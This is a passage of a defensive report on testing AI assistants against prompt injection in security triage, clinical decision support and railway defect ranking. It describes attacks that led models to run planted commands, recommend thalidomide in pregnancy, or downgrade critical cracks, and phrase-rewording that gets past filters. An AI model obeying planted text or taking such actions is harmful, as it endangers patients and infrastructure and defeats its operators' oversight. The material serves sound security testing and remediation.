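All of these models are now old, but the last column shows why a baseline is useful. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on malicious ones, so a general readiness to change things accounted for much of its problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command, but the planted text probably did affect it, because it ran other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the malicious trials and none of the harmless ones. The comparison is rough, because the harmless logs were not copies of the malicious ones with the attack removed.

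Sonnet's result of zero comes from only 32 different logs, each run five times. If the five runs of each log always agreed, the upper bound would be about 9%, rather than the 2.3% in Shah's interval.

Recognising an attack did not always prevent harm. Sonnet identified the planted text in 115 of the 160 trials, including some in which it then ran a dangerous command of its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro once identified a suspicious web address in a planted command, removed the address and ran the rest, which changed a setting on a live system. Among filters sold by cloud providers, Microsoft's caught one of the 32 malicious logs and Google's caught none, although both detected the same planted text without the log formatting around it. Shah reported the problem to Google, which replied that its reward programme did not cover bypasses of its safety filters.

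Telling the assistants to report their findings without running any fixes was much more effective. Seven of the eight models then ran planted commands never or almost never, but Llama still ran them 30% of the time. An operator can get a firmer guarantee by removing the assistant's ability to change anything, or by having software block each change until a person approves it. Neither measure protects the triage objective, because an assistant that can only read logs can still leave an attack out of its summary.

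Requiring approval also slows the response, which matters when an intruder is already inside. Canale simulated a policy that isolated an account or machine as soon as the model called an alert malicious with high confidence. The policy contained attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 minutes when a person reviewed every alert. But it contained only 17 attacks, versus 32 with human review, and two of its 16 actions a day disrupted innocent activity, such as an engineer working on an outage.

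## Clinical decision support: keeping advice safe

Many newer clinical decision support systems base their suggestions on a language model, which reads the clinician's notes and may also search guidelines and old records. A bad suggestion does no harm until someone acts on it, so a hospital can set its operational objective at either of two points. With invented numbers, an advice-level objective might be:

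> When someone has altered text that the system reads, at most 1 in 1,000 answers recommend a contraindicated drug. In ordinary use, the system declines to answer at most 5% of questions.

A contraindicated drug is one the patient should not take, for instance because of a pregnancy, an allergy or another medicine. A care-level objective concerns what happens after the advice:

> Even when someone has altered text that the system reads, no contraindicated drug enters the final treatment plan unless a clinician has seen the conflict and recorded a reason for accepting it. The checks delay at most 5% of ordinary prescriptions.

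The advice-level objective is much easier to test. A tester can ask the system thousands of questions, compare the answers with a list of contraindications, and use paired baselines to find how many of the bad answers the attack caused. If the system passes, clinicians will seldom have to catch this kind of error. If it fails, the tester knows that an attacker can change the advice, but not whether any patient would have received a contraindicated drug.

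The care-level objective is closer to what the patient needs because it also covers the clinician, the pharmacist and the prescribing software. But a system can pass simply because clinicians ignore its advice. A hospital can also fail for reasons unrelated to the AI, since clinicians sometimes prescribe the wrong drug on their own. The tester therefore needs to know how often that happens when clinicians work without the tool. If patients ask a chatbot directly, there may be no clinician to check the advice, and only the advice-level objective still applies.

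### Intended use and essential performance

Two ideas in medical-device regulation resemble these objectives. One is a device's intended use, which is the purpose its manufacturer declares, usually including the condition, the patients and the users. It corresponds to the part of an objective that defines which cases the objective covers. If a manufacturer intends a tool for doctors who treat adults, its safety tests may not cover a parent who asks about a baby. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) recommends setting safety thresholds in advance to suit the intended use and the local setting.

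The term "essential performance" comes from IEC 60601-1, the international safety standard for medical electrical equipment. It means, roughly, the performance of a clinical function that would create an unacceptable risk if it were lost or degraded beyond stated limits. For example, an infusion pump must deliver a drug at the set rate within a stated margin. An operational objective likewise starts from an unacceptable result and describes a function rather than a component.

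However, the manufacturer sets those limits for its own product, so essential performance fits the advice level better than the care level. Only the hospital decides who checks a prescription. The standard is also about electrical equipment, and software that only gives advice may have no stated essential performance.

Neither idea specifies an attacker. Lee, Jun and colleagues argue in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (2025) that US and European rules concentrate on normal operation and do not require tests against attackers. This seems somewhat overstated for the United States, where the law has required makers of connected devices to submit cybersecurity plans since 2023. But that law does not specifically require them to address whether planted text can change a device's advice.

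### Attacks on the user's messages

Lee and colleagues tested this with 12 scenarios, each a six-turn conversation in which a patient describes a problem, asks for treatment and then asks about safety. In the attacked version, a program added hidden text to the request for treatment before the model received it. In some scenarios the text used the patient's details to promote a product such as red ginseng. In the most dangerous ones it cited invented studies or guidelines, for example to support taking thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

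They ran every scenario three times with the attack and three times without it on three small models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They then tried a revised attack on three flagship models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5), using only the thalidomide scenario:

| | Unsafe advice with the attack | Unsafe advice without it |
|---|---|---|
| Three small models, 12 scenarios | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 4 of 108 (3.7%) |
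| Three flagship models, one scenario | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. But the 94.4% counts any unsafe recommendation, so it is not quite a violation rate for the advice-level objective. Five of the 12 scenarios were about red ginseng alone, where the danger is often that the patient goes without proper treatment. The results by type of drug suggest that the three scenarios with the clearest contraindications accounted for 27 attacked dialogues, and that the attack succeeded in 24 of them, or 89%. In the other three, Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide.

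The breakdown by severity is less reliable. The list of scenarios implies 36 attacked dialogues with high potential harm and 45 with extremely high potential harm, but the results reverse these counts. The paper's widely repeated figure of 91.7% for the most dangerous scenarios uses one of these counts as its denominator, so the overall figures are safer to use.

The unattacked dialogues also help interpret a later turn, when the patient asked for follow-up advice. In the opioid scenarios, 18 of 36 attacked dialogues still included the unsafe recommendation at that point. But 10 of the 36 unattacked dialogues also included it, in a mild form, so the attack may account for only about eight of the 18.

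The flagship result shows that an attacker could get a leading 2025 model to recommend thalidomide in pregnancy. It comes from 15 trials of one scenario, so it gives little evidence of how often an attack would succeed with other drugs.

#### What the attacker needs

The attack assumes that malicious code in the user's browser, perhaps from a compromised extension, adds hidden text to messages on their way to the model. This could happen, but an attacker with that much control could probably also change the reply on its way back. They could then display a recommendation for thalidomide without getting the model to produce it, and no improvement to the model would prevent this. A hospital worried about this attacker should start by securing its browsers.

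Lee and colleagues did not test an attack limited to putting text into a referral letter or a web page, so the study is only indirect evidence about such attacks. They do cite demonstrations of them elsewhere.

Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies and judged that only 11 used scenarios resembling real clinical interactions, meaning that a clinician could plausibly ask the question in routine work. A preprint by Lee on the same kind of attack did not meet this criterion. The criterion is sensible for tests of everyday reliability, but it would rule out nearly every security test, since attackers do not follow clinical routine. For a security test, the scenario is realistic if the attacker could plausibly get the text into the model's input.

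### Attacks through records and guidelines

*The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) considers a weaker attacker, who can add one passage to a patient's record or to the documents the system reads, but cannot change the question, the model or its instructions. In one example, the system correctly recommends a preventive drug for a newborn exposed to HIV. After the attacker adds a note claiming that expert consensus favours reassurance, the system recommends reassurance instead.

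On exam-style questions, planted passages changed between 22% and 61% of correct answers to the wrong answer the attacker wanted, depending on the system. The highest rate was for a group of agents that discussed each case, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, an old model. The same model working alone gave the attacker's answer 52% of the time. Discussion is a weak safeguard here because every agent reads the same planted passage.

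Sakib and colleagues also found that a model often rejected the passage if they asked about it separately. They took cases in which a system had followed the planted text, then asked its model to check that text against the patient's symptoms and test results. The model rejected it 84–89% of the time. They turned this into a defence:

1. A model separates the patient's findings from clinical judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations.
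2. If any judgement in the record supports the system's decision, a model checks each judgement against the findings alone.
3. The software removes the judgements that fail, and the system decides again.

This reduced the success rate of attacks on the exam questions to between 4% and 7%. Accuracy without an attack fell by at most 0.4 percentage points, so the defence did not work by blocking useful answers.

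The defence helped less in the test closest to the advice-level objective. *MPIB* (2026) is a benchmark of 9,697 cases, some of which place unsafe recommendations in documents that the system retrieves. Sakib and colleagues tested the defence on 582 of these cases. Between 26% and 33% of the written answers were harmful without the defence, and between 12% and 20% were harmful with it. Even the lowest rate, 12%, is more than 100 times the invented ceiling of 1 in 1,000. The defence also depends on the patient's findings being true, so a forged test result would probably be harder to catch than a forged opinion.

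#### Choosing between two guidelines

Many systems search a collection of guidelines so that their advice does not depend only on what the model learned in training. In the preprint *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone tampers with a guideline. For each of 500 invented patients, they showed each model a genuine guideline excerpt and a copy with one misleading change, such as a deleted allergy warning or a wrong dose. The model had to choose the more trustworthy one. The 21 models picked the altered version in 40.6% of 10,500 choices.

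Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time, so the models did only a little better than chance. The order of the excerpts made a large difference. The models chose correctly 82.3% of the time when the genuine guideline came first, and 36.7% when it came second.

A simple calculation suggests how little the content mattered. Suppose the models recognise the genuine guideline in a share *d* of cases, whatever the order, and otherwise guess, with some preference for the first excerpt. The two accuracies then add up to 1 + *d*, because the preference helps in one order exactly as much as it hurts in the other. This gives

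*d* = 0.823 + 0.367 − 1 = 0.19

On this account, the models told the excerpts apart about one time in five and otherwise guessed, choosing whichever excerpt came first in about 78% of those guesses. Their stated reasons fit this account, since they described the two guidelines as equivalent in two-thirds of the wrong choices.

An attacker who could get a doctored guideline to the top of the search results would therefore have a considerable advantage. A real system might not even retrieve the genuine version for comparison. The study did not test whether a model that chose a doctored guideline would then give dangerous advice. The model might choose the version without the allergy warning and still avoid the drug because the allergy is in the patient's notes.

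The preprint's results for the ten kinds of change also need to be read with caution, because they cover 12,002 choices and the design allowed for only 10,500. Its most alarming finding, that models did worst when the change affected safety, depends on those results.

The hospital does not have to leave this choice to a model. It can obtain guidelines directly from the bodies that publish them and have ordinary software reject any file that differs from the approved copy.

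#### Newer models

Published attack tests for clinical advice do not appear to cover the flagship models of late 2026 yet. Cortico Health's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* scores recent models on 900 clinical safety cases. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 73.5 points, too close to the next four models to separate them, while the much older Llama 3.1 8B scored −116.6, worse than a rule of escalating every patient. But the headline results measure ordinary safety and do not mention an attacker, so they are more useful as a baseline than as evidence of resistance to attack. Newer models probably resist Lee and colleagues' fixed attacks better than the 2025 models did, but adaptive attacks still succeed against strong models in other settings. A hospital would have to measure the attack success rate for its own system.

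A good result for one kind of misuse may not carry over to another. In November 2025, Modi, Alex and colleagues asked six chatbots to write health disinformation, and ChatGPT and Claude produced none (*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, 2026). A month earlier, Lee and colleagues had got models from the same two companies to recommend thalidomide in pregnancy, in a test where the user was the victim rather than the attacker.

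### From harmful advice to the patient

Sebin and Karaman Sebin divide the path from an AI's vulnerability to a patient's harm into five stages: the vulnerability, the AI's behaviour, the response of people and their working routines, the resulting decision, and the harm. The attack studies above stop at the second stage. The best evidence on the later stages comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in Kenya that has used a tool built on GPT-4o since 2024. No attacker was involved, so the results show what happens after a system makes ordinary mistakes.

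Most patients at these clinics see clinical officers, who are not doctors but can diagnose and prescribe independently. In the first version of the tool, the officer pressed a button to get comments on the case. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 of these encounters from July to September 2024. In 2025, Penda replaced that version with one that checks the notes automatically and displays a green, yellow or red signal. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the new version with 9,691 patients.

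| Stage | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Encounters with a harmful recommendation, first version | 115 of 1,469 (7.8%) |
| Decision | Encounters where harmful advice reached the final record, first version | 67 of 1,469 (4.6%) |
| Patient | Treatment failure within 14 days, second version | 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without |

The first two rows are related by a formula much like the one for an impostor who has to pass two checks:

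care-level rate = advice-level rate × share of harmful advice that clinicians accept

Here this is 7.8% × 58%, or about 4.6%. The clinicians accepted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%), 25 in full and 42 in part, and stopped the other 48.

By contrast, the tool led clinicians to remove or reduce only 22% of the risks that reviewers found in the clinicians' original notes. Clinicians therefore seemed to follow harmful advice much more readily than good advice, but some of the difference may reflect a reluctance to change anything. In many of the cases that reviewers rated most serious, the tool had only endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then changed nothing would seem to have accepted harmful advice, whereas accepting good advice usually meant changing the plan.

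The ratings also depended on the reviewer. One reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 cases with major safety concerns. According to OpenAI, an earlier internal audit by Penda found no harmful advice in 100 outputs. If the true rate were 7.8%, the chance of a random sample of 100 containing none would be about 1 in 3,500, so the reviewers and Penda's auditors probably used different standards or looked at different kinds of cases. "Harmful" is too vague for a failure criterion, which is one reason to write the objective in terms of contraindicated drugs.

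#### What the trial can rule out

Follow-up of the 2024 cases found no patients injured by the harmful advice. In the trial, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that the tool helped or harmed patients overall.

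An independent review attributed none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool. Even if the reviewers recognised every case, the zero-failure calculation shows that finding no events caused by the tool among 4,693 patients is still consistent with a rate of about 1 in 1,600. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. An attacker may aim to cause a rare harm, for instance by targeting pregnant patients, so a trial without an attacker cannot show that care would stay safe under attack.

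Care can also change without a clear change in patient outcomes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits at Penda's clinics, and found that those with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. If improvements of that size hardly affect treatment failure within two weeks, a similar increase in errors might also go unnoticed. This is a good reason to state the care-level objective in terms of the treatment plan, which a tester can inspect without waiting for patients to become ill.

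Kenya's medical-device regulator decided that the tool was outside its scope. Regulators elsewhere may decide differently, and duties to report device incidents can depend on that decision.

### Whether clinicians catch bad advice

The care-level objective relies heavily on someone noticing that the advice is wrong. US law relies on this too. It exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation themselves.

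Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this kind of review in a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients from written cases. PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that the clinicians, from 13 US states, got 73% of diagnoses right without AI. Advice from a systematically biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, to about 62%. Sebin and Karaman Sebin add that images explaining what had influenced the model gave no significant protection.

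The clinicians did worse with bad advice than with no advice, which suggests that they weren't working out each diagnosis independently and using the AI only as a second opinion. They still reached the right diagnosis in most cases, so review offers some protection. But the study doesn't support treating a clinician's approval as proof that the advice was sound. It used written cases and a model with a built-in bias, so the drop in accuracy could be larger or smaller with real patients or deliberate attacks.

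A smaller study found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives these results:

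| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The AI was simulated and made far more errors than a hospital would tolerate, so these rates may not apply to everyday practice. But the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions first, much as clinicians may receive months of good advice before an attacker's planted text arrives.

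*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. Omissions may be especially hard to notice. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) found that two physicians who read only the AI's answers flagged almost none of the ones in which an attack had removed mention of a patient's disease.

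Clinicians can also be too sceptical. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had given a red alert. They rated the advice safe in 918 and unsafe in 42, but judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716. In at least 634 of those 716 cases, the experts had rated the advice safe. Telling clinicians to trust the tool less might therefore keep them from following some harmful advice but leave more problems untreated.

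### Checks that do not depend on the advice

A hospital can better protect the treatment plan with a check that uses none of the text the attacker may have altered. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle in Health Systems* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an assistant could prepare changes to a patient's medicines but need a clinician's approval to update the medication list. The prescribing software could then apply a fixed rule, like the rail operator's rule on crack length. If the patient's record includes a pregnancy and the new drug is thalidomide, the software would block the prescription and show the clinician those two facts instead of a persuasive paragraph.

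The rule works only if the record includes the pregnancy and the attacker cannot edit that field. It also covers only the conflicts on its list. If the list is too long, the software will interrupt clinicians with trivial warnings. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that people accept fewer alerts as they repeat. The care-level objective therefore limits the share of ordinary prescriptions that the checks may delay.

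The hospital should test the whole arrangement under normal working conditions with simulated patients, because planting dangerous advice in real consultations would be unethical. To show with 95% confidence that the violation rate under attack is at most 1 in 1,000, the tester would need 2,995 independent attacked cases without a violation, which would take a great deal of clinicians' time.

Testing the two stages separately costs less. Suppose an attack produces a contraindicated recommendation in 2% of automated tests, and clinicians and prescribing software together let through 10% of a sample of those recommendations. The care-level rate is then about 0.2%. The sample must come from recommendations the attack actually produced. If the tester writes obvious errors instead, clinicians may catch nearly all of them and the estimate will be too low.

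## Reporting a violation and repairing it

A test measures how often an attack works. The system's owner also needs to know whether the result is a security failure, how urgent it is and what to change.

### Five verdicts

Allahbakhsh and colleagues distinguish five outcomes of a test:

| Verdict | Example | What the owner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | A contractor's text makes the rail assistant mishandle 21 of 120 critical defects | Treat the risk, by repairing, restricting or withdrawing the system |
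| Conditional penetration | A planted web page gets a triage assistant to close a serious incident, but only if a setting lets it close alerts unaided | Remove the condition by changing the setting or permission, or add human review |
| Behavioural susceptibility | Planted text makes a clinical tool praise a brand of bandage, but its drug recommendations stay safe | Monitor the tool, test further and consider giving the model less authority |
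| Ordinary model failure | The rail assistant mishandles 2 of 120 critical defects when reports are honest | Pass the problem to whoever is responsible for the model's quality |
| No penetration observed | Nobody opens a face-recognition door with a printed photograph in 300 attempts | Keep the record, and claim nothing about attacks outside the test |

The rail test gives two verdicts, one for the attack and one for the baseline. The baseline failures can be the more urgent problem. At 40 critical defects a month, a baseline rate of 1.7% means the assistant mishandles about eight a year with no attacker involved (interval about two to 28). If contractors tried to hide ten defects a year with one report each, a 17.5% rate would add only about two. The attack could become more common once contractors learn that it works, but repairing only the security problem might not prevent most of the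 failures.

The five verdicts do not include one for inconclusive results, which a tester sometimes needs. A penetration is confirmed only if the attack "repeatedly or sufficiently" causes violations, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues do not define "sufficiently". Suppose the attack had hidden three of 120 defects. With an assistant whose true failure rate was exactly the ceiling of 1 in 100, three or more defects would be hidden in about 12% of such tests. The tester would have shown that the assistant can mishandle a defect under attack, but not that it exceeds its ceiling. The tester should report the count and run more cases.

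### The evidence record

Allahbakhsh and colleagues list nine elements as the minimum for a finding. Each one lets a reader check something:

| Element | What a reader cannot check without it |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Whether a real attacker could do what the tester did |
| Operational objective | Whether the changed behaviour matters to the mission |
| Influence surface | Which channel the attack used, and whether other systems share it |
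| Attack scenario | Whether the same steps work for someone else |
| Induced behaviour | What the AI did, as opposed to other software or a person |
| Objective violation | Whether the behaviour met the failure criterion |
| Reproducibility evidence | Whether the result was a fluke, and whether it applies to the current version |
| Operational impact | How urgent the repair is |
| Remediation guidance | Whether the proposed repair addresses the cause |

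The details saved for each trial, such as the model version and the tool calls, are the evidence for reproducibility. If people act on the AI's output, the record should also describe how the output affected their judgement.

### The rail finding on one page

With some further invented details, the finding might read:

> A contractor can hide critical defects by writing instructions in a report. The objective is that when contractors manipulate report text, the assistant mishandles at most 1 in 100 critical defects, where mishandling means ranking a defect below same-day repair, or leaving it out of the shift report, without an engineer's sign-off. The testers acted as a contractor with an ordinary account, who can write reports but cannot change the photographs, the model, its prompt or the repair list. For each of 120 critical defects, they submitted an honest report, reset the system,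 and submitted the same report with a sentence telling automated readers to file the defect as minor. The assistant mishandled 21 defects with the added sentence (17.5%, 95% interval 11.7% to 25.3%) and two without it (1.7%, interval 0.5% to 5.9%). Twenty defects failed only with the sentence and one failed only without it; if the sentence had no effect, a split this uneven would occur about twice in 100,000 tests. In 14 of the 21 cases, the assistant both ranked the defect below same-day repair and left it out of the shift report. In the other seven, it did only one of these, so engineers could still have found the defect. Trains would keep running over any defect they missed. The test ended when the shift report went out, so it did not measure how often engineers would notice. The objective allows for five reports per defect, but the testers sent only one, so the rate for a persistent contractor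 may be higher. An appendix gives the model and prompt versions, settings, retrieved reports and logs for all 240 runs. The assistant should immediately lose the ability to lower a defect's rank or omit it from the shift report. Engineers should recheck open defects in the minor band, because a contractor may already have used this method. In the permanent repair, measurements that contractors cannot edit should set each defect's starting rank.

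Allahbakhsh and colleagues reject the description "the model was fooled" as too vague. In this case, it would be equally true if the sentence had only made the assistant praise the contractor's workmanship. A manager reading it could not tell whether trains were at risk, and a developer might respond by training the model to recognise that one sentence.

### Scoring severity

Security teams usually rank findings with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores them from 0 to 10. OWASP explains that in version 4.0, assessors rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability separately for the flawed system and for other systems the attack affects. The base score also reflects how easy the attack is.

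The rail contractor needs a network connection and an ordinary account, and the attack is simple. An assessor who counts only the assistant's loss of integrity might rate that loss low because the attack changes one entry, which gives a base score of 5.3 (Medium), or high because the entry matters so much, which gives 7.1 (High). Neither score reflects how often the attack works, how much authority the assistant has, or whether anyone can reverse the error in time. The CVSS base score also omits an organisation's own circumstances, including danger to people, though the organisation can adjust its score for them.

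OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), now at version 0.8, adds an allowance for what an AI agent can do:

AIVSS = (*C* + (10 − *C*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

Here *C* is the CVSS score. *F* is the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, tools and memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if the flaw is theoretical. *M* is 1 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation and 0.67 for strong mitigation.

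The rail assistant might score 1 for autonomy because it reorders the list without approval, 1 for memory because it searches old reports, and 1 for its reliance on natural language. With 0.5 each for tools, context, unpredictability and opacity, and 0 for the other three factors, *F* is 5. The lower CVSS score, 5.3, then gives an AIVSS score of 5.3 + 4.7 × 0.5 × 0.97, or 7.6.

| What the contractor's text does | CVSS base score | AIVSS | Railway's own criteria |
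|---|---|---|---|
| Hides a critical crack | 5.3 (Medium) | 7.6 (High) | Medium or high severity, a violation |
| Makes the assistant praise the contractor's work | 5.3 (Medium) | 7.6 (High) | Low severity, no violation |

Each system can give a hidden crack and a flattering sentence the same score, although the two systems assign different severity bands. An assessor could distinguish the two violations by rating the crack's integrity loss as high, which raises its AIVSS score to 8.5. That is still in the High band, and OWASP advises treating scores within a band as equivalent.

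The formula explains why. If *k* stands for *F*/10 × *T* and there is no mitigation, it simplifies to

AIVSS = (1 − *k*) × *C* + 10*k*

This is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10, and the weight on 10 grows with the agent's abilities. In an agent that scores 1 on all ten factors, even a trivial flaw gets at least 9.7 if someone has demonstrated it. In OWASP's example of an insider who poisons the documents a public-relations agent uses, the score rises from 5.8 to 8.9. Strong mitigation caps every score at 6.7, so no finding can rank above Medium. OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier that sets this cap provisional.

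AIVSS therefore seems better at showing how risky an agent's setting is than at ranking the findings within it. In line with this use, OWASP recommends restricting the agent when the allowance is much larger than the CVSS score, because patching the flaw alone will not reduce the risk much.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues regard severity scoring as unresolved. They want it to cover likelihood, consequence, the AI's authority and whether people can reverse its actions, but they offer no formula. Multiplying the four scores would let a low likelihood give a derailment a low severity score. It seems safer to start with the worst credible consequence, then ask how far the AI's authority lets an error spread before someone can stop it. Likelihood can then help decide how soon to act.

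For the railway, the consequence is a derailment. Engineers do not open defects in the minor band, so the assistant's decision to put a defect there is effectively final. An engineer can restore a defect's rank in seconds, but this helps only if it is done before the rail breaks. Since a single report succeeds 17.5% of the time, the operator should restrict the assistant the same day.

### Who has to be told

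The engineers and the manager responsible for track safety should be told first, because real cracks may already be in the minor band. The vendor should be told next, because its other customers may have the same weakness. It needs the scenario, the versions and the logs, even if it decides, as some vendors do, that this kind of prompt injection is not a vulnerability. An entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, makes sense if the weakness is in the vendor's product, but it would not help anyone else if the cause is a prompt that the railway wrote for itself.

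#### The EU AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains that an incident or malfunction is "serious" only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
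- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A misclassification alone does not trigger the duty to report, so a violation in a harmless test does not have to be reported. Indirect harm does count, and in one of the Commission's examples, an AI wrongly classifies a patient as low risk and the doctor then misses an illness. The provider normally has 15 days to report, but only 10 if someone dies and two if critical infrastructure is seriously and irreversibly disrupted.

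As of December 2026, this duty probably has little practical effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers and deployers (the organisations that use them) must do. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But a provider probably cannot owe a report on a high-risk system before the rules defining such systems apply. The duty of deployers to alert a system's provider was also postponed.

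The rail assistant may never come under Article 73. The Act's list of high-risk infrastructure uses includes road traffic but not railways, and the Act leaves AI in rail equipment mostly to rail product laws.

If the EU classes the underlying model as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, its supplier may have separate reporting duties, which already apply. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines of two to 15 days for these suppliers, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights. One contractor's sentence in a test would not trigger these deadlines.

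#### Rules that cover potential harm

Some other laws require reports even when no harm has occurred. The NIS2 Directive, which covers cybersecurity in essential services including railways, requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. An incident can be significant if it was capable of causing severe disruption, even if it did not. The EU's Medical Device Regulation also covers malfunctions that might have led to death or serious harm, and US rules require manufacturers to report malfunctions likely to cause such harm if they recur.

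For systems within the scope of each law, the duties compare roughly as follows:

| Event | AI Act, Article 73 | NIS2 | Medical Device Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test on a copy finds a violation | No report | No report, because no live service was affected | Possibly, if the same fault is in a device already on the market |
| Staff stop a real attack before it does harm | No report | Report if it could have caused severe disruption | Probably report if the device's fault might have caused serious harm |
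| A real attack leads to a death | Report within 10 days, once the high-risk rules apply | Report | Report |

For medical devices, the AI Act will require reports only of fundamental-rights breaches, since the device rules already cover injuries. Software that gives clinical advice but is not legally a device falls outside the device-reporting rules in both the EU and the United States. From 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act as adopted in 2024 will also require makers of digital products to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, though authorised tests do not count as exploitation.

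After a real incident, an urgent repair can destroy evidence. Article 73 forbids providers to alter the system before informing the authorities if the changes could affect a later investigation. The Commission's examples of such changes include software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files. An operator should therefore save a complete copy of the system and its logs, restrict the live assistant's permissions if people are in danger, and tell the authorities about the change.

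### Repairing the system at four layers

Allahbakhsh and colleagues group controls into four layers. The resource layer protects what the system runs on, and the influence layer limits what an attacker can feed it. The behavioural layer limits what the AI can do, and the objective layer protects the mission even if the AI gets something wrong. The railway could repair its system at each:

| Layer | Repair | What it leaves open |
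|---|---|---|
| Resource | Only the checking software and named engineers can write to the repair list | The contractor's attack, which used an ordinary account |
| Influence | The ranking step receives locations and measurements from the inspection equipment, but none of the contractor's free text | False information through any channel the contractor can still reach, such as the photographs |
| Behaviour | The assistant can raise a defect's rank but not lower it, and cannot merge reports from different locations | A defect that starts with the wrong rank |
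| Objective | A fixed rule sets the starting rank from measured crack length, and software adds every same-day defect to the shift report | Defects that the equipment does not measure |

The resource repair would not have stopped this attack, but it prevents someone from bypassing the other three repairs. The fixed rule protects the objective most because it does not depend on the model's judgement. The fixed policy that sent the riskiest security alerts straight to analysts had the same advantage.

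Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) similarly observe in *SoK* that the most effective defences for AI in critical infrastructure are "rarely model-only mitigations". They recommend bounded deployment, in which the AI has narrow permissions and reaches its tools through a controlled interface, people approve important actions, and operators can undo changes. For the railway, undoing changes requires keeping each defect's previous ranks, so that engineers can restore the ranks of all affected defects at once after discovering an attack.

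The operator could also have engineers check a random sample of minor defects. If the assistant puts 60 defects a day in the minor band and an engineer checks 12, a hidden crack has only a 20% chance of being found that day. But if contractors hide ten cracks over a year, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Sampling would therefore probably reveal that someone was attacking the system, though it would do little to protect trains from any particular crack.

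#### Why blocking one phrase is not a repair

The quickest fix would be a filter that rejects any report containing "file as minor". If the operator reran the same 120 attacked reports, the filter would catch all of them and the vulnerability would appear to be fixed. But the contractor could write "treat as low priority" instead, use another language, or split the instruction between two reports. They could also falsely write that an engineer had inspected the mark and found it harmless, which contains no instruction to filter.

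The filter doesn't fix the cause, which is that a contractor's text can lower a defect's rank. Allahbakhsh and colleagues make the same point about an agent that still treats retrieved text as authoritative after a filter has removed one malicious pattern. A filter may still be useful as an alarm, because a report containing such a phrase is a good reason to check the contractor's other work.

### Testing the repair

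Suppose the railway makes all four repairs and then tests the system on 300 critical defects from its archives, none of them among the 120 that guided the repairs. The testers use new attacks, send up to five reports about each defect and change the wording after each failed attempt, but they find no violations.

A system with a true violation rate of 1% would produce this result 4.9% of the time, by the zero-failure calculation. The test therefore supports the 1% ceiling with just over 95% confidence, but only for contractors who manipulate text.

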